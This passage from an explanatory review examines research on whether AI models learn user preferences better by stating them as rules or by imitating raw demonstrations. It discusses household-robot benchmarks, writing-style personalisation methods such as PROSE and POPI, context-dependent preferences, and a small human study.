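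### Sonnets, countdowns and wrong rules

Zheng and colleagues then looked for the cause. They first suspected that reasoning simply puts too much text between the examples and the answer. To test this, they had six models write irrelevant text before answering. The models recited one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer, so distance does some harm. (Some of the models refused to count down from 200 or 400, which spoiled part of the test.)

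On two of the datasets, however, reciting poetry or counting down did less harm than reasoning about the problem, even when the filler was longer. So the content of the reasoning must itself have caused some of the harm.

A reordering test supported the same conclusion. The researchers removed the final answer from each model's reasoning and put the rest before the examples, so the model could read its own reasoning but the examples again came directly before the question. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but lower than when the model answered directly with no reasoning in the prompt.

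Zheng and colleagues next tested finding the rule separately from following it, much as the true-preference condition separates prediction from planning. In one test, the models had to write the rule down. In the other, they received the correct rule and had to apply it. On both datasets, the models were worse at finding rules than at following them. Xu and colleagues found the same for most of their models, although the two papers make different recommendations based on this result.

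In the problems with made-up words, models found the right rule and could also apply it only 5.3 per cent of the time, but when they reasoned before answering, they were right 16.7 per cent of the time. About two thirds of their correct answers must therefore have come from something other than finding and applying the right rule. In one list problem, Llama 3.1 405B had to transform [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. It wrote a mistaken program that would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40], and then gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93].

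Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model answers partly from the rule it has written and partly from an implicit sense of the pattern, which it also uses when it answers directly. On the list problems, correct reasoned answers came with a wrong written rule and a right direct answer 7.5 times as often as with a right rule and a wrong direct answer. With made-up words, the ratio was 3.6. These ratios leave out problems where both the rule and the direct answer were right, and they can't show what happened inside a model, since the direct answer comes from a separate run. But they fit the earlier finding of *MIRAGE* (2024) that language models rarely rely on the rules they state, and do better by comparing a new case with similar examples.

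In a kitchen, a robot like this might write "she washes everything before cutting it" and then correctly leave the bread unwashed. A user who corrected the sentence would be correcting a rule the robot hadn't followed.

### Newer tests and reasoning models

The 16 models in the main experiment did not include reasoning models, because these can't answer directly. Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models separately on three datasets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5), and o1-mini and QwQ-32B did clearly worse. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much text. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones at inferring hidden rules in chess, poker, dice games and blackjack. It traces the failures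 to splitting the problem badly, solving a part wrongly, or summarising the result wrongly, and proposes ways of structuring the reasoning to prevent each.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models have since improved greatly on grid puzzles like those in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so direct answers may no longer do better.

The gap between stated rules and behaviour seems to persist. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests rule-finding in text games and reports that models can still succeed while identifying the rule poorly. Success and rule-finding generally went together, but only weakly on procedural tasks (a correlation of 0.36). The paper attributes some successes to copying. When there are few options and the right one already appears in the demonstrations, a model can repeat it without finding any rule. Copying would also work for the user who keeps fruit on the bed, since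 the bed appears in all three of her demonstrations.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026), by contrast, concludes that better rule-finding directly improves the answers. On two collections of problems with images, the models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. In three examples, existing reasoning models missed the rule and answered wrongly, while the paper's own model, ERIM-3B, got both right. The conclusion may be true, but a more capable model would probably be better at both stating rules and answering, so the correlation alone doesn't show that stating the rule helped.

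### How both results could be right

The disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the two experiments have different baselines. For eight of their nine datasets, Zheng and colleagues told the model that the examples follow a rule, pattern or function, even when they asked for a direct answer. Their direct condition therefore corresponds to the silent condition of Xu and colleagues, where the model is told to look for something. Compared with that condition, stating an option-level preference improved Gemini's result by 0.28 edits and worsened Llama 3's by 0.43. Neither result conflicts much with *The Curse of CoT*. It is still unclear why stating the preference helped both models at the sequence level.

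The accuracy of the first stage is likely to be part of the answer. Let q be the probability that the stated preference is right. A robot that plans only from its statement succeeds with probability

q × P(success | right statement) + (1 − q) × P(success | wrong statement)

Suppose a robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time when it first states the correct preference, 10 per cent when it states the wrong one, and 60 per cent when it plans from the demonstrations without stating any. Stating the preference then helps only if q, the chance of stating the correct one, is above 0.59. GPT-5.5 identified option-level preferences correctly 92 per cent of the time, and at that rate the robot would succeed 88 per cent of the time. If it identified only 40 per cent of preferences correctly, it would succeed 44 per cent of the time and would do better without stating them.

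The list of possible preferences makes a high q much easier to reach. The household models only had to recognise the right rule among 290, whereas the models in *The Curse of CoT* had to come up with one from countless possibilities and often wrote a wrong one. Adding a list of candidate functions to the number problems, or removing the list from the household problems, would show how much the list matters.

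Whether to remove the demonstrations also depends on q. Removing them puts the statement next to the plan, which avoids the harm from distance. But it also removes the examples, which in *The Curse of CoT* led to many correct answers even when the stated rule was wrong. With the made-up words, a planner given only the stated rule would have been right in little more than 5 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent when the model also had the examples. A planner given both can sometimes recover from a wrong statement, but its prompt is longer and it may ignore the statement.

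Familiar concepts probably help as well. A language model has learned many associations for "fruit", "wash" and "before", but none for an invented word that means "repeat three times". The results of Zheng and colleagues loosely fit this explanation. Direct answers had a relative advantage of 42 per cent on symbolic problems but only 10 per cent on text problems, although some of the text was invented.

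Stating the preference may have helped more at the sequence level because the plans are longer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that written reasoning helps most on tasks with several steps that build on one another. A sequence-level plan has about 36 actions, and the model has to keep the subtasks in the right order throughout. A sentence such as "prepare the fruit before cleaning the counter" sets that order before the first action. Putting a grape in a bowl doesn't require consistency over many steps, so writing the preference down first helps less. Swamy and colleagues give a similar explanation for why reward models helped with full summaries but hardly at all with two-word ones.

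The survey also reports that written reasoning can hurt when a task involves learning a rule with exceptions. Household preferences often have exceptions. For example, a user might wash grapes and apples but not bananas, and wash berries only when there are guests. A robot that compares today's fruit with what she did before might serve her better than one that first has to summarize her habits in a sentence. The published results for Xu and colleagues' benchmark don't separate preferences with exceptions from those without, so they don't show when writing down the preference starts to do harm.

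## Do stated preferences carry over to new scenes, new tasks and real people?

A stated preference is most useful if it still applies when circumstances change. The argument for reward functions was that a penalty for cutting dirty fruit would still apply in a kitchen with the sink on the other side of the room. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a preference stated in words transfers to unfamiliar scenes, whereas "implicit imitation stays bound to the rooms it was learned in".

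### A different room

The evaluation has two settings. In the first, the demonstrations and the test share a room and its objects. In the second, they share only the preference, so a model might watch the user take an orange to the bed in one house and then have to infer what she wants done with a grape in another. The table gives the percentage of preferences each model named correctly.

| Model | Input | Option: same room | Option: new room | Sequence: same room | Sequence: new room |
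|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 95.01 | 92.48 | 86.90 | 78.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Text | 95.18 | 91.28 | 86.42 | 76.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 65.89 | 63.28 | 68.21 | 52.10 |
| EILEV | Video | 46.93 | 38.33 | 37.53 | 32.69 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 33.25 | 36.87 | 33.12 | 24.85 |

The sequence-level results don't fully support the clean split Xu and colleagues see, in which text models lose little and video models lose more. The video model Gemini lost 16 points, compared with 9 for the text model GPT-5.5. But EILEV, which also uses video, lost only 5, fewer than either text model.

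EILEV also started from a lower accuracy, so it had fewer points to lose. The text models lost 10 to 12 per cent of their same-room accuracy, EILEV lost 13 per cent, and Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT lost about a quarter. These relative losses fit the claim better. The order reverses again when mistakes are counted, because GPT-5.5's mistakes rose by 68 per cent and Gemini's by 51 per cent. At the option level, Gemini and GPT-5.5 lost about the same number of points.

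A more serious problem is that all five models had to name the preference. Without results for models that left it unstated, the table compares only types of input and can't show that stating a preference helps it carry over. The text models lost 9 or 10 points on sequence-level preferences even though they never saw any wallpaper or lighting. Unfamiliar objects may account for some of that loss. GPT-5.5 also accepts video, so running it on both text and video would at least separate the effect of the input from the effect of the model.

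Testing the claim about imitation requires edit distances for end-to-end and two-stage plans, both in the room where the demonstrations took place and in a new one. The benchmark's ordinary tests already use a new scene, where Gemini's sequence-level distance is 24.51 end to end and 12.57 in two stages. If the distances in the same room were 18 and 11, the move would add about 6.5 edits for imitation and only 1.6 for the two-stage method, as Xu and colleagues would predict. If they were 20 and 8, the move would add about 4.5 edits for both methods. Stating the preference would then still be the better method in both rooms, but it wouldn't carry over to new scenes any better than imitation does.

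They also report that the video models succeeded on "largely disjoint samples" in the two settings, and take this as a sign that what the models learned depended on the room. The description can be only partly true of Gemini. Its two sequence-level accuracies add up to 120 per cent, so if both settings used the same test cases, it must have succeeded in both on at least 20 per cent of them, or nearly two fifths of its successes in the new room. For a weak model, a small overlap could be due to chance. If LLaVA-NeXT's successes fell at random, it would succeed in both settings on only 8 per cent of the cases.

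Action-level preferences, which the main experiments leave out, may be the hardest to carry over in words. A user might cut apples into 3-millimetre slices and bread into 12-millimetre slices, and call both thin. A robot that has stored "she likes thin slices" after watching her cut an apple can't determine from those words how thick to slice bread, and the video of the apple wouldn't help much either.

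New objects are a smaller change than a new room. *TidyBot* (2023), by Wu, Antonova and colleagues, was an early direct comparison of summarised rules with raw examples on objects the system hadn't seen. Suppose a robot knows that the apple and the pear go in the bowl and the mug goes in the cupboard. It can place a kiwi by comparing it with those three examples, or by first writing the rule "fruit goes in the bowl" and then applying it. Xu and colleagues count TidyBot among the early systems that handled preferences in narrow domains such as tidying. They say more recent work on household robots is mainly about storing and retrieving information about a user.

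### Learning a writing style from samples

Several research groups have compared stated preferences with raw examples on writing tasks. In these studies, a demonstration is a text the user has written or edited, and the preference is her style. Putting her old texts in the prompt is in-context imitation, while a description of her style is an explicit preference representation.

In 2024 Gao, Taymanov and colleagues published PRELUDE, a test in which an assistant writes summaries and emails for simulated users with hidden preferences. One user wants summaries for young children, with short sentences and playful language. Users edit drafts that don't satisfy them, and the assistant's penalty grows with the amount of editing. Their method, CIPHER, compares the draft with the edited text and writes a description of the preference behind the changes. For the next draft, it retrieves the descriptions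 from similar tasks. Gröner and Chiou (2026) report in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* that CIPHER, which combines retrieval with a separate step for inferring preferences, needed the least editing of the methods Gao and colleagues compared.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in PRELUDE. Some of its preferences, such as "clear", describe how language models write anyway, so an assistant can satisfy them without learning anything. The user also starts from the assistant's draft, which influences what she writes.

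Edit distance was also a poor measure. In a test where assistants received different parts of the true preference, the correlation between the quality of their information and the amount of editing needed was only −0.43, partly because a model can word a text in many ways from the same instructions. This is less of a problem for household plans because their actions have no synonyms.

In their replacement, PLUME, the user and the assistant write separate versions of the same text. GPT-4o plays the user, and a language model scores how well the assistant's text satisfies each part of the true preference, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to 2 (clearly shows it).

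They also propose a new method, PROSE, in which the model drafts a text using its current description of the user's style, compares the draft with what the user wrote, and revises the description. It repeats this up to five times. Then it splits the description into parts, scores each part against the user's other texts, and drops the parts that those texts don't support.

A household robot could do the same. If it had written "she washes everything before cutting it", it would plan to wash the loaf. She doesn't wash the loaf in the recorded session, so the robot would narrow the rule to fruit. If it had also written "she holds the apple in her left hand", it might drop that rule after checking it against the session with the pear.

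The table gives average scores on PLUME across four models, Qwen2.5 in two sizes, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

| Information about the user | Summaries | Emails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.09 | −0.91 | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| PROSE's description | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Raw writing samples | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and raw samples | 1.34 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
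| The true preference | 1.71 | 1.95 | 1.83 |

Raw samples beat CIPHER by 1.23 points and PROSE by 0.30. They closed 84 per cent of the gap between knowing nothing about the preference and knowing the true one, compared with 73 per cent for PROSE and 40 per cent for CIPHER. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CIPHER, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had to adapt it to learn from finished texts instead of edits. Nearly two thirds of PROSE's lead over CIPHER also came from better-worded prompts, since a version of PROSE that follows CIPHER's simpler procedure scored 0.74.

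PROSE did better relative to raw samples when the model was stronger. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE scored 1.35 and raw samples 1.32, nearly a tie. PROSE's descriptions use about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the samples, but producing them takes many more model calls.

Using raw samples and descriptions together gave the best average, but all of the improvement over raw samples alone came from emails. The two kinds of information seem to suit different preferences. Raw samples worked best for overall form, such as writing in the style of a tweet. Models trying to describe that style tended to list features, like emojis and one or two particular hashtags, without naming the style itself. Descriptions worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical in a paper review.

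Sixteen people also compared the resulting texts. They preferred PROSE with raw samples over raw samples alone 69 per cent of the time, and over CIPHER 92 per cent of the time. But they judged the texts by the simulated users' preferences, and none of the comparisons was between a description alone and samples alone.

Two descriptions can look about equally accurate but differ in how useful they are. CIPHER's descriptions scored 1.44 for similarity to the true preference and PROSE's scored 1.49, on a scale where the true preference itself scored 3.87, yet PROSE's led to much better writing. Performance also fell by 11 per cent when Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the parts of a description by length instead of keeping the model's order.

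### Training the summary to be useful

Since an accurate summary of a user's preferences may not be useful, a developer could train a model to write summaries that are useful. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots. Each data point is a pair of answers, one of which the user preferred. One model reads four or eight of these pairs and writes a summary z of the user's preferences. Another model, the generator, reads the summary and answers new requests x.

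The training signal comes from pairs the summariser hasn't seen. For each answer y, the summary changes the generator's log-probability by

Δ(y) = log π(y | x, z) − log π_ref(y | x)

where π_ref is a fixed reference model that doesn't receive the summary. The loss is

−log σ(β × [Δ(preferred answer) − Δ(rejected answer)])

with β a small constant and σ the same function as in the earlier formula for human comparisons. Suppose a user wants simple explanations, and her summary raises the log-probability of a simple answer by 4 and lowers that of a technical one by 6. With β = 0.1, the term inside σ is 1 and the loss is 0.31. A summary that raised both answers equally would have a loss of 0.69, however true it was.

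For each user, the summariser writes eight candidates, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those with the lowest loss. A penalty keeps its wording close to that of the original model. The objective doesn't explicitly reward short summaries, but on one dataset they shrank from about 540 tokens to about 50.

GPT-4o then compared two answers, one written with information about the user and one without, and judged which suited her better. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it chose the answer written with the information, so 50 means the information made no difference. Both models were 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. ELIX covers explanations at five levels of education, Review media reviews with a particular sentiment and length, and Roleplay conversation with invented people who have detailed personalities.

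| Information given to the generator | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | 49.3 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| Summary from an untrained model | 47.4 | 57.7 | 39.4 |
| Trained summary | 63.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| Raw examples, generator also trained | 56.1 | 89.5 | 38.7 |
| Trained summary, generator also trained | 64.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 |

With an untrained generator, the trained summary beat raw examples by 14.5 points on ELIX, 27.5 on Review and 20.1 on Roleplay. The untrained summary did about as well as raw examples, so summarising alone does not explain the gain. Brevity does not explain it either, since the untrained model's win rate on ELIX was still 47.5 per cent when Chen and colleagues told it to write short summaries.

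Before training, the summaries were long and much the same for every user. After training, one user's summary mentioned "child-centric language and simple definitions", and another's mentioned technical jargon. Writing these summaries is close to picking a label, because a choice among five levels of education conveys at most 2.3 bits. Roleplay has no such short list of possibilities, and the trained summaries there were only slightly better than having no information.

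Training the generator as well removes much of the trained summary's advantage over raw examples. Raw examples then did slightly better on Review, although the summary kept its lead on ELIX and Roleplay. On AlignX, a set of forum discussions, Chen and colleagues measured how often the summary or the examples moved the generator towards the answer the user preferred. Across the four parts of the test, the summary was 0.9 to 2.7 points ahead of raw examples when the generator was untrained, but 2.1 to 3.5 points behind when it was trained. Chen and colleagues suggest that the summariser had learned to leave out details that the untrained generator couldn't use but the trained one could have.

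A written summary can also carry over from one model to another. Chen and colleagues gave the trained summaries to eight models not used in training. On average, the summaries beat raw examples on all three datasets, by 7.7 points on ELIX, 17.0 on Review and 9.6 on Roleplay. On ELIX, however, DeepSeek-R1 won 79 per cent of comparisons when given raw examples and 71 per cent when given the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 also did slightly better there with raw examples, though the intervals overlap for both models. On Roleplay, Claude Sonnet 4 won only 14 per cent of comparisons with raw examples and 38 per cent with the summary, so it would have done better without either.

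This portability depended on how they trained the summariser. When they alternated between training it and training the generator, using a smaller Llama model, the summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens. These summaries still worked with the generator trained alongside the summariser, but with the original, untrained generator the win rate fell to 17 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for summaries from the usual training. A statement in ordinary words can evidently come to depend on a particular generator, much as a learned vector does.

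### When the preference depends on the situation

Chen and colleagues assume that a user's preferences are fairly stable, but in *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) they vary with the situation. One simulated user is a researcher who wants help with a paper. He wants the writing to focus on classical methods when he works with a collaborator called Dr Chen, because the two have disagreed in the past, but on computational methods when he works with Dr Park, who favours them. An assistant that stored only "he likes classical methods" would choose the wrong focus for the paper with Dr Park.

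The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. The user never states the preference, but complains about the answers until one satisfies him. The model has to work out which preference applies to the new request. Xu and colleagues spare their models part of this work by giving them three relevant demonstrations, and they acknowledge that a real robot would first have to find those in its memory.

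Kim and colleagues split each preference into parts and measure precision (the share of parts in the model's answer that are right) and recall (the share of parts in the true preference that the answer includes). Suppose a user wants fruit washed, peeled and cut small when her grandchildren visit, and the model's answer is that she wants it washed, cut small, served in a bowl and topped with yoghurt. Two of the answer's four parts are right, so precision is 50 per cent. The answer includes two of the three parts of her preference, so recall is 67 per cent.

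The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about as well, with a precision of 49 per cent and a recall of 65 per cent. When the prompt contained only the conversations in which the relevant preference applied, its precision rose to 70 per cent and its recall to 85 per cent. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

The models also wrote a response to each new request, and GPT-4o scored it from 1 to 10 for how well it satisfied the preference. DeepSeek-R1 got 7.68 with the whole history, 8.95 with only the relevant conversations, and 9.66 when the prompt stated the true preference. So difficulty finding the relevant conversations accounted for 1.27 of the 1.98 points between the lowest and highest scores, and difficulty extracting the preference from them accounted for the other 0.71. This agrees with the finding in KnowAct that models can follow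 a preference once somebody has picked out the one that applies.

An inspection of 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences supports this. In 86 per cent of them, the model had taken a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B made the same mistake in 40 per cent of its worst cases. In half of its worst cases, Llama had inferred only what common sense or the request itself suggested, without using the earlier conversations.

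Some users in the benchmark change their minds, and most models did better with them than with consistent users, though the two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did not. Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to models relying on recent conversations, which are the right ones to use after a change of mind. A robot that did the same would adapt quickly when its user stopped washing grapes, but it might abandon a rule about her grandchildren because they hadn't visited for a month.

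Kim and colleagues tested whether written summaries would help by having each model summarise every earlier conversation and then work only from its summaries. The score for inferring preferences rose by 13 points for Mistral 7B, the weakest model. Strong models gained little, and reasoning models did slightly worse than with the full conversations. Most of the gains were in recall, while precision remained low, so the summaries helped a weak model extract a preference from each conversation but not choose among those preferences.

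A stored sentence could include the context, as in "cut fruit small when the grandchildren visit". But if the grandchildren always visit on Sundays, the model could wrongly pick Sunday as the cue.

### From shampoo to cleaning products

A preference may also extend to topics the user has never mentioned. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, environmentally friendly beauty products may want similar cleaning products (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Natural Personalization*). The paper's benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users, each with ten preferences and three more that follow from those.

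The conversation history never mentions the three extra preferences. It reveals the original ones in one of four ways, from a direct statement to remarks about good and bad experiences spread over several conversations. Guo and colleagues lengthen the history with unrelated chat, up to a total of about 247,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 rates the answers on whether they recognise the preference, follow it, and are helpful.

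Scores fell as the history grew and as users became less direct. They fell further when the unrelated chat came between the preference and the question, even though the total length stayed the same. So a preference the user mentioned long ago is harder for a model to use than a recent one. This is a reason to include a written list of preferences in every prompt, although the benchmark didn't test this.

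All seven models did worse on the extra preferences than on the original ones. When a sentence was added reminding them to consider the user's past preferences, five of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher on the extra preferences than they had on the original ones without the reminder. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but not enough to do the same.

As in the silent condition of the household experiment, these models could evidently infer more about a user than they did unprompted. With the longest histories, though, a reminder helped less than a search that added the five most relevant earlier exchanges to the prompt.

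The results come from a single run with simulated users. GPT-4.1 also wrote the extra preferences as reasonable consequences of the original ones, so a high score shows that a model draws the same conclusions as GPT-4.1. A real person who buys eco-friendly shampoo may clean her oven with the strongest chemical she can find. A model is more likely to get her oven cleaner wrong if it relies on the rule "she prefers eco-friendly products" than if it only records that she buys this shampoo, because the rule covers oven cleaner too. However, a stated rule also makes the mistake easier for her to correct.

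### Thirty people and a summary to edit

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulated users. Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of PRELUDE first with simulated users and then with people, and used GPT-4o to write the summaries in both cases.

The experiment had three conditions. In the baseline, GPT-4o summarised each article without any information about the user. In the raw-example condition, its prompt contained up to five of the user's earlier edits, each with the original and the edited summary. In the stated-preference condition, GPT-4o kept a written list of the user's preferences and updated it after every edit. Each summary's score was its similarity to the user's edited version, so a summary the user left unchanged got a perfect score.

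With simulated users, the two methods were about equally good, except that raw examples did worse when the audience was a high-school class. Both beat the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving for the rest of the 20 articles.

For the experiment with people, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 adults and asked each to revise ten summaries for either young children or busy managers. Sixty-four participants finished. The researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who did not change the first summary, which left 30.

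| Condition | People | Change from first summary to last |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | No significant improvement |
| Raw examples | 13 | No significant improvement |
| Stated preferences | 8 | Significant improvement (p = 0.003) |

Gröner and Chiou don't trust this apparent success for stated preferences. All eight people in that condition seemed to have simply cut sentences, with little or no rewording. Their software also took longer to load, because GPT-4o had an extra step, and the exclusions affected this condition more than the others. The delays may have driven away the people who cared most about the task. Those who remained could have raised the score just by doing less, since the measure can't distinguish a better summary from a lazier edit.

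Each test also compares the first and last summaries within a single condition. A significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, especially when they have 8 and 13 members. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method benefited people, contrary to their simulation. They note that they used simple versions of the methods, without CIPHER's search for similar cases, so better versions might have worked better.

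People's preferences were harder to infer than those of the simulated users. Their edited summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated users. The simulated users rewrote more, in a more extreme and more consistent style, so GPT-4o needed only one example to learn it. If other simulated users behave the same way, the results for PROSE, POPI and CUPID may also overstate how easily a model could learn what a person wants.

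People were less consistent partly because they stopped editing when a summary was good enough. Someone who would never have written a sentence may leave it in if it's already there. If people form some of their preferences as they choose, the draft may even change what they want. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.37) with how little they edited, so the edits were a poor record of what they thought of the summaries.

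The experiment didn't test people's own habits either, because the participants were writing for an audience the researchers had assigned. To test habits at home, researchers would have to follow people in their own kitchens long enough to see which habits persist, and then ask them whether the robot had got those habits right.

Some of the stated preferences were poor. After one edit, GPT-4o correctly wrote that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it left out the old and new lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter. The raw examples contained both lengths, but people in the condition that used them saw no significant improvement either.
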